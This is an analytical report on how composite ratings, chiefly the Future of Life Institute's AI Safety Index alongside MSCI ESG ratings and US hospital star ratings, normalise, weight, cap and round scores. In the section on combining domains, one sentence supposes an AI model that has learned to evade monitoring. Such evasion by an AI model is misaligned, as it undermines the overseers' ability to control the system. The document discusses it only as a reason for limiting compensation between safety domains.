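This is min-max scaling, except that the minimum and maximum are benchmarks that MSCI normally sets within the bottom and top 5% of the industry's scores. Companies below the lower benchmark get 0, and those above the upper benchmark get 10. In MSCI's example, the benchmarks are 2.9 and 8.1, so a company with an average of 6.0 gets 10 × (6.0 − 2.9) / (8.1 − 2.9), or about 6.0. In an industry with benchmarks of 2.9 and 6.0, the same company would get 10.

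MSCI argues in its defence that environmental and social risks mostly depend on the industry, and that its ratings concern how well a company manages the risks that matter financially. Knowing that two banks both pollute less than a steelworks does little to help an investor choose between them. MSCI also says that its benchmarks stop ratings from changing whenever a company joins or leaves. It has found that new companies that disclose little can lower the minimum score used to set the scale, which raises everyone else's rating. In industries where this happens, it ignores companies with less than two years of ratings when it sets the minimum.

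One objection is that this system treats tobacco as its own industry, so a top rating there means that a company manages its risks well for a tobacco company. A reader who takes it as a general endorsement will be misled. MSCI partly limits this problem by raising an industry's top benchmark to 6 if it is lower, so an industry in which every company does poorly may have no company with the highest grade. It also scores governance on one scale for all industries before the adjustment. But the final letter grades are still relative, and the current definitions from MSCI (2026) describe companies "in comparison to global industry peers".

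A more serious objection to using MSCI's method for a safety rating is that it would barely register an industry getting better or worse as a whole. MSCI gives investors stable ratings by choosing benchmarks partly to "minimize unidirectional changes", which in practice means keeping upgrades and downgrades roughly in balance. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. If the whole industry retreated by the same amount, the companies' relative scores would not change.

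MSCI also changes its benchmarks often. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) lists ten interim updates between March 2022 and July 2025, one of which covered 21 industries. Raters of AI labs could copy MSCI's practice of giving each update a date and version number, which lets readers check whether a company's rating changed at the same time as the scale.

Relative information is still useful, and a rater can publish it next to an anchored score. ISS STOXX, another sustainability rater, gives each company both a rank among its industry peers and a score from 0 to 100, where 50 is the threshold for good performance in that industry.

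AI developers are all in one industry, but Chinese developers work under different laws. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers notes on Chinese regulation and asked them to hold every developer to the same standard. This seems better than comparing Chinese developers only with one another, because the notes can help a reviewer interpret the evidence while a D still means the same thing for every developer.

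### Letters as numbers

Turning letter grades into grade points is also a form of normalisation. Letter grades have an order but no defined distances between them, which is why JRC's *Step 4* (2018), a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, classes categories as an ordinal scale. Averaging grades requires distances, which the Future of Life Institute's scale sets at 0.3 or 0.4 of a point between neighbouring grades, except for a gap of 0.7 between F and D-.

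That exception can change which lab leads. Suppose one reviewer gives Alder a C+ and another gives it an F, while both give Birch a D+. On the grade-point scale, Birch leads by 1.30 to 1.15. If an F were worth 0.4, a normal step below D-, Alder would lead by 1.35 to 1.30. It is hard to say which value for an F is right, because an F covers everything from a feeble effort to none at all, and moving from no effort to some might well deserve a double step.

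The question matters because 18 of the 54 domain grades in the Summer 2026 Index are Fs. Even so, with equal weights, any set of numbers that gives a better letter a higher value produces the same order of the nine developers from the printed grades (calculated here). With each developer's six letters arranged from best to worst, Anthropic's best grade is at least as good as OpenAI's best, its second at least as good as OpenAI's second, and so on. The same is true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and of every other neighbouring pair down the list, once Alibaba Cloud is placed above Z.ai.

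This result has two limits. It is based on the printed letter grades, which don't always give the same order as the published scores, as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud show. It also applies only to the order of the labs, not to the size of the gaps between them. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 of a point and OpenAI leads DeepMind by 0.27, but whether the first gap is larger depends on how many points separate the letter grades. A rater who doesn't want to assume any spacing can report the median of the reviewers' grades, which for B, C+ and C is C+ whatever the spacing.

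### Does an absolute standard avoid all this?

The Future of Life Institute's absolute standard eliminates the newcomer problem from the arithmetic, since no developer's score is used to calculate another's. If the institute had rescaled the overall scores by min-max, adding Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 edition, would have raised xAI's score from 8 to 14 out of 100 (calculated here).

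Letter grades still require a choice of endpoints. Somebody has to decide what earns an A, just as somebody has to decide whether the scale for outside tests should end at 10 or 40. The standard for an A is harder to check, because readers can recalculate a score with a limit of 10 tests instead of 40 but have no way to recalculate a grade based on a reviewer's idea of excellence.

Reviewers may also compare developers without meaning to. The institute's evidence sheets list the companies in adjacent columns, and its results summary praises Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers. This doesn't prove that comparison affected any grade. A rater could test for it by asking a second panel to grade the mid-ranked companies without seeing the top-ranked ones. If the grades went up, the standard would be partly relative.

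A standard can also be relative because of its wording. The background material for reviewers includes a European code of practice that calls for "at least state-of-the-art" tests of a model. The institute says that this material does not set grading thresholds. A reviewer who used the phrase as a threshold would grade every developer against the best current practice, and the others would fall further short whenever the leader improved.

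An absolute standard can be much stricter in one domain than in another. In the Summer 2026 Index, grades for Governance & Accountability run from F to B, while those for Existential Safety run only from F to D+. Even if the low marks are deserved, the narrower range means that Existential Safety does less to separate developers in the overall score, although its official weight is the same.

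## Weights: what the rater assigns and what counts in the result

Each domain in the Future of Life Institute's Index has a nominal weight of one-sixth, meaning that the rater assigns it that share of the total score. A domain's effective weight is the share of the differences in final scores that it accounts for, which can be much higher or lower. If an exam question carries half the marks and every student answers it perfectly, its nominal weight is 50% but its effective weight is zero, because any differences in students' total marks come from the other questions.

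### Calculating effective weight

The usual formula is:

effective share of domain i = w_i × cov(x_i, S) / var(S)

Here w_i is the domain's nominal weight, x_i stands for the developers' scores in that domain, and S stands for their composite scores. The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation, so it grows as scores spread out. The covariance, cov, is positive if developers that score above average in the domain also tend to score above average overall. The domains' shares add up to 100%.

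If two uncorrelated indicators have variances of 1 and 9 and each has a nominal weight of half, the composite has a variance of (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5. The first indicator's covariance with the composite is half its own variance, or 0.5, so its share of the composite's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 10%. The second indicator's covariance is 4.5 and its share is 90%. A rater who gave the two indicators equal weights has in practice ranked developers mostly on the second.

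Z-scores give indicators the same variance, but correlations between indicators still affect how much each one counts in the total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. By the formula above, publications account for 23% of the differences in the total, and teaching and administration for 39% each (calculated here). Teaching and administration count for more because staff who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so the two scores tend to move the total in the same direction. The same would happen in a safety rating if two domains both rewarded a habit of publishing things.

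### Effective weights in the AI Safety Index

The table applies the formula to the letter grades in the Summer 2026 Index. The shares are this report's own calculations, and they are approximate because they are based on the printed letters.

| Domain | Nominal weight | Effective share | Standard deviation of grades | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
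| Current Harms | 16.7% | 14.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Safety Frameworks | 16.7% | 17.5% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Information Sharing | 16.7% | 18.5% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Risk Assessment | 16.7% | 18.9% | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Governance & Accountability | 16.7% | 19.8% | 1.04 | 0.97 |

Existential Safety has little more than half the effective weight of Governance & Accountability because its grades vary little between developers, with six of the nine getting an F. The effective weight of Current Harms is below one-sixth for a different reason. Its grades vary almost as much as those of most other domains, but they rank developers in a different order. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a full grade point ahead of Meta in this domain, which cancels part of Meta's lead elsewhere.

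If the Index were only a ranking, the low share for Existential Safety would be a fault, or at least something to disclose. Readers would reasonably assume that the domain accounts for a sixth of the differences between labs, when it accounts for about a tenth.

It matters much less for a rating, where the question is whether any lab is good enough, because the nominal weight still determines how far a bad grade lowers a developer's score. Existential Safety does least to separate the developers from one another, but if all nine started with an A+ in every domain and lost points for each lower grade, it would account for 20% of the points lost, the largest share. Information Sharing would account for 14%, the smallest (both calculated here).

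The nominal weight also determines how much a better grade raises a developer's overall score. A developer that goes from an F to a B in any domain gains half a point overall, whatever grades its rivals get. If Anthropic alone raised its Existential Safety grade from D+ to B, the domain's effective share would rise from 10.7% to 16.6% (calculated here), without the institute changing anything.

The institute could raise the effective share to one-sixth now by giving Existential Safety a nominal weight of about 25% and the other domains 15% each (calculated here). But after Anthropic's improvement, it would have to cut the weight to about one-sixth to keep the effective share the same. That cut would reduce the credit for progress in the domain just as a developer started to make some. It seems better to keep the nominal weights as they are and publish the effective shares next to them.

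A low effective share can still indicate a bad scale. A scale with more steps at the bottom might separate the six developers that got an F. The institute's numerical domain scores may already do this to some extent, and publishing them would let readers calculate the effective shares properly.

### Can a rater tune the weights?

Paruolo and his colleagues prefer to measure an indicator's influence by its correlation ratio, which is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. If the relationship between the indicator and the composite is linear, this equals the square of their correlation. One of their objections to effective shares is that they can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as portions of a whole. This happens when developers that do well in a domain tend to do badly overall. Unlike effective shares, correlation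 ratios don't add up to 100%, so the researchers rescale them when comparing them with nominal weights.

They applied this to two university rankings from 2008. The Times Higher Education Supplement gave the ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching, a weight of 20%, but the ratio's rescaled influence was only 9%. Surveys of academics and employers, which measure reputation, had a combined weight of 50% but an influence of about 61% (calculated here from the published ratios). In the Shanghai ranking, the weights were either 10% or 20%, but the indicators' influence ranged only from 14% to 19%. Universities with many Nobel laureates also tend to have many highly cited researchers, so the indicators largely repeat one another.

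The effect was even stronger in the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index. Enrolment in education had a weight of 11% and income per head 33%, yet the two had nearly the same influence. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

A rater might respond by deciding how much influence each indicator should have, then calculating the weights that would produce it. Paruolo and his colleagues tried this with five indices and found that four would need at least one negative weight, which means that a better result on that indicator would lower the total.

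*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to relationships that aren't straight lines. A computer tries out different weights until each indicator's influence is as close as possible to its target. The paper's first case is the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its publisher gave reporting practices a weight of 40% and the other three components 20% each, but reporting practices had 30% of the influence, and safeguards and quality controls had 28%. Giving reporting twice the influence of each of the others required a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards. When negative weights were ruled out, nearly all the weight went to reporting, which still missed the target and moved South Africa down 31 places.

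The method worked well on an index of how much water the land can hold back in 4,789 European river basins. The index's five indicators were only weakly correlated, and moderate changes to the weights gave all five the same influence. Becker and colleagues recommend using the calculation to learn about an index and warn against applying the results blindly.

AI safety domains look more like the mining index than the water one, since the labs that lead in one domain mostly lead in the others. How influential a domain looks also depends heavily on the measure. The squared correlation with the total is 0.90 for Existential Safety and 0.89 for Risk Assessment (calculated here), so the two look equally influential on the correlation ratio, assuming linear relationships. On effective shares, Risk Assessment counts for almost twice as much as Existential Safety. The only three developers above an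 F in Existential Safety are also the top three overall, so a grade in that domain is a good clue to the total even though it adds little to the gaps between labs. The effective share is more useful for explaining those gaps, while the correlation ratio is better for finding a domain that repeats information from the others.

### The hospital ratings that weighted themselves

Until 2021, a statistical model set many of the weights in the US government's hospital star ratings. CMS set the weights of the seven measure groups used at the time, after consulting technical experts, patient advocates and the public. Mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience counted for 22% each, and three groups covering the process of care counted for 4% each. Within each group, the weights of the individual measures came from a latent variable model.

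Such a model assumes that the measures in a group all reflect one hidden quality, such as how safe a hospital is. It estimates that quality from what the measures have in common when they rise and fall together, and gives each measure a higher "loading" the more closely it follows the estimate. Measures that cover more patients also tend to get higher loadings.

This produced very uneven loadings in the safety group, which had eight measures, six of them infection rates. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), by YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale research centre that developed the ratings for CMS, shows that a measure called PSI-90 historically had a loading above 0.90, while none of the other seven exceeded 0.20. PSI-90 is a composite of ten complications, from pressure ulcers to sepsis after surgery.

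In May 2018, CMS sent hospitals a preview of their next ratings. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago would drop from five stars to three, although the data showed improvement in many areas. According to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, the model had moved most of the safety weight from PSI-90 to complications after hip and knee replacements, which affect far fewer patients. CMS had kept the same method but updated PSI-90 with data from a new period and new weights for its components, which changed the correlations enough to cause the shift.

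Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years* reports that Rush analysed the formula and objected that a single measure, first PSI-90 and then hip and knee complications, had made up about 98% of the safety score. If that figure is right, one measure accounted for nearly 22% of a hospital's overall score. Splitting the weight evenly among the safety measures would have given it less than 3% (calculated here).

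CMS disputed Rush's findings, according to Hospital Peer Review. Rush's claim that CMS had "miscalculated" the ratings is debatable, since the model seems to have worked as designed. But the loadings published by CMS's own contractor support Rush's main complaint about the balance of the weights.

The AAMC (2018), which represents American medical schools, reported that CMS postponed the new ratings on June 12, 2018, to allow more analysis and "to address stakeholder concerns". It is uncertain whether Rush's analysis caused the delay, an idea the Journal of AHIMA attributes to speculation in the trade press. When CMS next published ratings, in February 2019, PSI-90 was dominant again and Rush had four stars.

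Dan Adelman of the University of Chicago, who studied the case, pointed out that a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose stars. This could happen even if it improved relative to all other hospitals (Medical Xpress, 2019). Suppose a hospital scores 80 on PSI-90 and 40 on hip and knee complications, with weights of 90% and 10%. Its safety score is 76. A year later it scores 85 and 50, but the weights have switched, so its safety score falls to 53.5. Adelman compared this to a teacher who announces at the end of term how much the quizzes and papers count, based on how the students did.

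The model also fit the safety group poorly. CMS's contractor tested whether each group had a single common factor. Its guideline was that the strongest factor should explain at least three times as much variation as the next. The ratio was 9.6 for mortality but 2.3 for safety, perhaps because avoiding infections and avoiding surgical complications are different skills. The contractor also tried splitting the safety group in two and replacing PSI-90 with its ten components. With these changes applied to past data, the loading for hip and knee complications went from 0.42 to 0.98 and back to 0.43 in three successive editions.

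The American Hospital Association (2019) told CMS that ratings should change only when performance on the underlying measures changes significantly. CMS later replaced the model with a simple average that gives every measure in a group the same weight, so that hospitals can better anticipate their ratings, according to its summary of the new rules, *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System and Ambulatory Surgical Center* (2020). CMS first used this method for the April 2021 ratings. It also standardises the measures, so differences in spread no longer distort their effective weights much, though correlations between them still can.

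### Four ways to choose weights

Raters of AI labs can give everything the same weight, ask experts to set the weights, derive them from the data, or let each reviewer decide.

Equal weights are easy to understand, stay the same from one edition to the next, and protect the rater from accusations of choosing weights to favour a particular company. But the rater still influences the result when it decides how many indicators each topic gets. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives equal weight to 166 indicators, 57 of which concern the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the total. The AI Safety Index has the same problem on a smaller scale. Three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers whether the company's legal structure lets anyone put safety before profit. Equal weights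 within the domain would give whistleblowing three times the weight of legal structure. If the institute weighted all 37 indicators equally, regardless of domain, Information Sharing would get 27% and Existential Safety 11% (calculated here).

Experts can set the weights by judging what matters most for safety. In one common procedure, each expert divides 100 tokens among the indicators. SaferAI's researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by their own view of how much each contributes to managing risk. They published the weights so that anyone who disagrees can substitute others. Experts can also give a heavy weight to a practice that few labs follow yet, or a light one to an indicator that is easy to game.

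Experts disagree about weights, and the rater chooses which experts to consult. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes of a similar problem that the importance of each factor varies from person to person, and that any attempt to find the right weights is controversial. CMS has considered letting patients set their own weights for hospitals. This would suit people who know what they want, but it would leave newspapers and regulators without a common score.

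Experts may also misunderstand the question. They usually assign weights by importance, but in an average, weights determine how much of a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. If governance has a weight of 20% and research 10%, a lab can make up for losing one point in governance by gaining two in research. Some experts who would call governance "twice as important" might reject that trade, so a rater should ask them about it directly, before they see any lab's scores.

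Deriving weights from the data removes these arguments about opinion. Adelman criticised CMS's model but acknowledged that it spared officials from setting each weight by hand and could easily incorporate new measures. When several imprecise measures reflect the same thing, a model can also extract what they have in common better than a simple average.

For AI safety, though, this method has a serious flaw, because statistical patterns don't show how important each measure is. Suppose only one lab tests whether its models can conceal dangerous abilities. A latent variable model may give that test little weight because it isn't closely related to the other measures. Other methods choose weights that separate the scores as much as possible. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* describes one that does this within limits set by experts. Applied to the Index, such a method would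 tend to reduce the weight of Existential Safety because nearly every developer fails it, which would hide the industry's worst weakness. Sample size is also a problem. CMS's weights were unstable even with thousands of hospitals, and the Index has only nine developers, so one changed grade could noticeably shift the correlations that a latent variable model relies on.

The Future of Life Institute weights domains equally but lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. Reviewers can then respond to evidence that no fixed formula covers. A reviewer could decide that Meta's whistleblowing policy should hardly count because of how the company has treated dissent. Developers also can't target the most heavily weighted indicators if they don't know which those are.

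Two reviewers who agree on the evidence can still differ by a whole grade if they weight it differently. Suppose a developer deserves an A for its tests of dangerous abilities and an F for its bug bounties. A reviewer who gives the tests 80% of the weight arrives at 3.2, a B, while one who weights the two equally arrives at 2.0, a C. With only a few reviewers in each domain, such a difference can move the average a lot, and because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether this has happened.

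The institute could fix most of this without giving up discretion. Each reviewer could write down rough weights for the indicators before grading and explain any later departure from them. The institute could then publish the weights without names, which would protect reviewers and let readers see how much of a grade depended on the evidence and how much on the reviewers' priorities.

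## Combining domains: compensation, caps and grade cut-offs

In the Summer 2026 Index, Anthropic has a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety. On the grade-point scale these average (3.3 + 1.3) / 2 = 2.3, so they add as much to its overall score as two C+ grades would. This is called compensation, where a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. The weights determine how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another, but the rater also has to decide whether to allow compensation at all.

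The Future of Life Institute takes the arithmetic mean of its domain scores, so high scores in some domains can compensate without limit for a low score in another. A developer with an A in five domains and an F in Risk Assessment would score (5 × 4 + 0) / 6 = 3.33, a B+, even if it had never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

Letting a high score offset a low one is reasonable when both scores measure safeguards against the same danger. Thorough external testing can make up for thinner in-house testing, for example, because either may find a given flaw. Compensation is harder to defend when two domains address different dangers. A developer that publishes its models' standing instructions earns credit under Information Sharing, but publishing them does little to help it control a model that has learned to evade monitoring.

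### Geometric means and minimum rules

One way to limit compensation is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. With six domains, the geometric mean is:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅ × x₆)^(1/6)

If all six scores are equal, this gives the same result as the arithmetic mean. The more uneven the scores are, the further the result falls below that mean. A minimum rule is stricter still, since the overall score is the lowest domain score. The table shows this report's calculations under all three rules, using the printed letter grades, so its first column differs from the published scores.

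| Developer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean barely changes the top three's scores. Anthropic loses only a tenth of a point, because its grades, a D+ among Bs and Cs, are fairly even. The other six all have an F in Existential Safety, and since an F is worth 0, each gets an overall score of 0, whether it has one F, like Meta, or five, like Mistral.

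Those zeros are partly an artefact of the letters, because an F can stand for any domain score below 0.7. Meta's geometric mean would be 0.80 if its score for Existential Safety were really 0.1, but 0.54 if it were 0.01. Its arithmetic mean would change by less than 0.02. A rater using the geometric mean therefore has to distinguish precisely between almost no effort and none, where a panel's judgement is probably least reliable.

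The geometric mean rewards developers more for improving in weak domains than in strong ones. If Anthropic went from a D+ to a C- in Existential Safety, its geometric mean would rise by 0.11. Going from a B+ to an A- in Information Sharing would add only 0.05. Either step would raise the arithmetic mean by 0.07.

In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. The change was meant to stop countries from fully offsetting a bad result in one area with a good result in another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula valued an extra year of life much less in poor countries than in rich ones, and that most users of the index were unlikely to notice such trade-offs.

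The same thing would happen in a safety rating. Suppose a rater takes the geometric mean of two domains, testing and governance. Alder scores 0.5 for testing and 3.0 for governance, while Birch scores 3.0 for both. Each then improves its testing score by 0.3. Birch's governance score could now fall from 3.0 to 2.73 without taking its total below the original, while Alder's could fall to 1.88. Because Alder's testing was so poor, a small improvement in it would offset a governance drop of more than a point, about four times the drop Birch could offset. An arithmetic mean uses the same exchange rate between domains at every score, and readers can see that rate in the weights, although it may be the wrong one.

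Under a minimum rule, a high grade in one domain cannot offset a low grade in another, but the score ignores five of the six domains. Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 1.3, although Anthropic has the better grade in four of the other five domains and the same grade in the fifth. A minimum rule might suit a certificate, where a developer has to meet every requirement to pass, but it is a poor way to compare developers that mostly fail.

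One formula in between averages the square roots of the grades and then squares the result, which gives Anthropic 2.50 and Meta 0.86. This penalises an F while still counting the other grades, but few readers would know what the number meant. A cap is easier to explain, and American hospitals already have one.

### The hospital safety cap

Safety of care makes up 22% of a hospital's summary score in the US government's star ratings, according to CMS. A hospital that scores one point below average on safety loses 0.22 points, which it can recover by scoring about 0.28 above average in each of the other four measure groups (calculated here).

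A few hospitals with poor safety scores still got the top rating of five stars because their scores in other areas compensated. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reported that 14 of the 695 rated hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety had five stars.

CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) sets out a two-stage response. In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get no more than four stars. From 2027, CMS will replace this cap with a one-star deduction for every hospital in that quarter, except those that have only one star. A five-star hospital will therefore still drop only to four.

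The cap affected 15 hospitals in 2026, or 0.5% of those with a rating. The cut will affect many more, as on 2024 data it would have lowered the ratings of 459 of 2,847 hospitals, or 16%, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*.

CMS intends the cap to address the "acute concern" that a hospital can earn the highest rating despite being among the worst for safety. It intends the cut to hold hospitals to a higher safety standard across the whole range of ratings.

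The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on CMS CY 2026 Outpatient ASC Proposed Payment Rule* (2025) opposed both the cap and the cut, arguing that a problem affecting 0.5% of hospitals did not justify a major overhaul. But the share is larger among top-rated hospitals, which a careful patient is most likely to consider. In 2026, 385 hospitals got five stars and CMS capped another 15, nearly 4% of the 400 that would otherwise have got five (calculated here). The objection also doesn't apply to the cut, which affects far more hospitals.

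The association's complaint about hospitals in the middle of the range is stronger. It expected the change to fall mostly on those with two or three stars, and argued that if the ratings work as intended, these hospitals' safety records have already counted against them. This is a weak argument against the cap, which is needed because other measures can outweigh safety in an average. But it is a good argument against the cut, because a two-star hospital has no high rating to hide its poor safety, and dropping it to one star just gives safety more weight. CMS could have done this openly by raising safety's 22% weight.

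The safety score also covers different things at different hospitals. In an example from the American Hospital Association, one hospital's score comes from bloodstream, urinary and bowel infections, and another's from complications after knee replacements and infections after colon surgery or hysterectomy. This difference matters more when a rating depends more on the safety score.

Hospitals with only one or two safety measures are exempt from both the cap and the cut, because CMS wanted to base any reduction on reliable data. We calculate from published CMS figures that this exempts 844 of the 3,203 hospitals rated in 2026, or 26%. The hospital association argued that hospitals with more measures are therefore more exposed. This is true when comparing them with exempt hospitals, but among hospitals with at least three measures, those with fewer may be at greater risk. An average of three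 measures usually varies more by chance than an average of eight, so a hospital with few measures is more likely to land in the lowest quarter through bad luck.

Raters of AI labs should avoid copying two further problems. The lowest quarter is relative, like the star clusters, so some hospitals will always be in it. CMS also has no plans to mark the capped hospitals on its public website or in its reports to the hospitals. A hospital can tell it was capped if its summary score lies in the five-star range, but a patient who sees its four stars won't know that poor safety is the reason.

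### A cap on the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index could use a similar cap with a fixed standard instead of a relative one. For example, it could limit a developer's overall score to one point above its grade for Existential Safety. The table shows how this would change the published scores, as calculated for this report. The other five developers would be unaffected because they have an F in that domain and already score less than 1.

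| Developer | Existential Safety | Highest score allowed | Published score | Capped score | Change in letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.3) | 2.3 | 2.66 | 2.30 | None (C+) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.3) | 2.3 | 2.28 | 2.28 | None (C) |
| Google DeepMind | D (1.0) | 2.0 | 2.01 | 2.00 | None (C) |
| Meta | F (0) | 1.0 | 1.32 | 1.00 | D+ to D |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to 0.02, although the order stays the same. Part of the drop comes from using the letter grade instead of the number behind it. A D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to almost 1.7, so if Anthropic's unrounded score for Existential Safety were 1.66 or more, the cap wouldn't affect it. A rater with access to the domain scores should use them.

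The one-point margin is also arbitrary, and small changes to it have large effects. With a margin of 0.95, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at 2.25, a C, while DeepMind would fall to a C- and Meta to a D-. With a margin of 1.5, the cap would change nobody's score.

A rater would need a good reason to single out one domain like this, and the best is that good work elsewhere can't replace what the domain covers. If a developer builds a system it can't control, a sound whistleblowing policy may help the public find out, but it won't restore control. The Future of Life Institute calls planning for this kind of risk a pressing need, and its reviewers judged the industry's attempts so far "entirely inadequate". Someone who agrees with the reviewers could reasonably find a C+ for any of these companies misleading.

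However, one of the domain's four indicators is support for outside safety research, such as funding and mentorship. This is valuable, but a developer could control its models well without providing any. A cap based only on strategy and on the monitoring and control of models in internal use would be easier to justify.

The domain also has to be one that reviewers can grade reliably, because a cap magnifies their errors. If Anthropic's score for Existential Safety is 0.1 too low, the error lowers its average by less than 0.02. Under a cap that applies to Anthropic, the same error lowers its overall score by the full 0.1. Anthropic would also get no credit for improving in another domain until it had improved in this one. The rater may want that, but it makes the overall score depend heavily on four indicators.

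Finally, the rater should choose the rule before seeing the scores. With a one-point margin, a cap based on any of the five domains other than Existential Safety would leave all nine scores unchanged (calculated here). A rater who chose Existential Safety after seeing the results would therefore be choosing the only cap that narrows Anthropic's lead.

A rule in words might work better than a formula. For example, the rater could announce that no developer with an F in any domain can get higher than a D overall. On the current grades, this would lower only Meta's overall grade, by one letter, as the one-point cap would. The rater could then print "D, limited by an F in Existential Safety" next to Meta's name, so that readers would know why the grade was limited, which CMS leaves patients to guess.

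### Where one grade ends

A cut-off can also give nearly equal scores different grades. The Future of Life Institute in effect rounds its overall scores down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earns only a C.

If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine developers would get a better grade (calculated here). Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still fail, as its score of 0.33 is 0.02 too low for a D-. One of the institute's key findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. That finding depends on the rounding. The broader point that poor safety isn't confined to one region still holds, since a score of 0.65 or 0.47 is very low whatever the letter.

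Rounding down means that a letter guarantees a minimum score, as a pass mark does. The drawback is that one slightly harsher reviewer can lower the letter, while an equally generous one can't raise it. If two reviewers give a developer a C+ and a third gives it a C, the average is 2.2 and the letter drops to a C. If the third gives it a B- instead, the average is 2.43 and the letter stays at C+.

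This matters most when readers compare editions. OpenAI had a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition and has a C now, while DeepMind had a C both times. If the institute rounded the same way in both editions, OpenAI's earlier score was at least 2.30, so a fall of as little as 0.02 could have lowered its grade. DeepMind could have fallen by as much as 0.28, from 2.29 to 2.01, and kept its C. The summer table has a downward arrow next to OpenAI's earlier grade and none next to DeepMind's, but it doesn't include the earlier scores, so readers can't tell which company's score fell further.

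Hospital star ratings have the same problem. CMS warns hospitals near a cut-off that their rating is more likely to change from one year to the next.

The simplest remedy is to publish the number with every letter grade, including grades for earlier editions and individual domains. The institute already does this for the current overall scores, so readers can see that OpenAI is much closer to a C+ than DeepMind is. News reports often omit the number, but readers can look it up.

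Numbers have a drawback too, because two decimal places suggest more precision than a handful of reviewers can provide. Nobody should choose Z.ai over Alibaba Cloud because it scored 0.88 to 0.87. Rounding to one decimal place would put both at 0.9. The rater would then have to base the letters on the rounded scores, or OpenAI would appear with a 2.3 and a C when 2.3 is the value of a C+. Basing letters on rounded scores would lower the cut-off for a C+ to 2.25, so OpenAI would get its C+ back.

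A rater could also add a buffer, for example by changing a developer's letter only when its score passes the cut-off by at least 0.05. This would have kept OpenAI at a C+. But a newcomer with the same score of 2.28 would get a C, so two companies would get different grades only because of their history. For a rating meant to hold every developer to the same standard, that seems worse than a developer occasionally missing a grade narrowly, provided the score is shown with the letter so readers can see how close it was.

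## Missing evidence and developers that decline to take part

A rater can't weight or combine scores it doesn't have, and for many indicators it has no evidence to base a score on. Suppose a rater searches Birch's publications for a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do something harmful, and finds nothing. Birch may never have run such a trial, or it may have run one and kept the results private. If the rater asks, Birch may decline to answer.

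### Absent, unpublished or refused

If Birch never ran a particular trial, its safety work has a gap. If it ran the trial but didn't publish the results, the gap is at most in its openness, and there may be a good reason for it, since detailed results could help someone plan an attack. A refusal to answer mainly shows how Birch deals with this rater, because a company can refuse whether or not it has run the trial.

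Raters often score all missing evidence alike. SaferAI, for example, gives a framework zero on any criterion it doesn't address, whatever the reason for the omission. This is fair as a score for the document alone.

The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to developers on April 20, 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't respond, and xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition. Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, so a developer that doesn't respond loses credit there. It also loses credit wherever its answers would have given reviewers evidence they couldn't find elsewhere. For example, sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which count under Governance & Accountability.

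The survey indicator has little effect on a developer's overall score, but it may determine the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add 4.0 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07, to the overall score (calculated here). Z.ai, which answered the survey, leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, by only 0.01.

The five developers that answered hold the top five places in the Index, and the four that didn't answer hold the bottom four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their scores. The published grades alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

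### When silence is bad news

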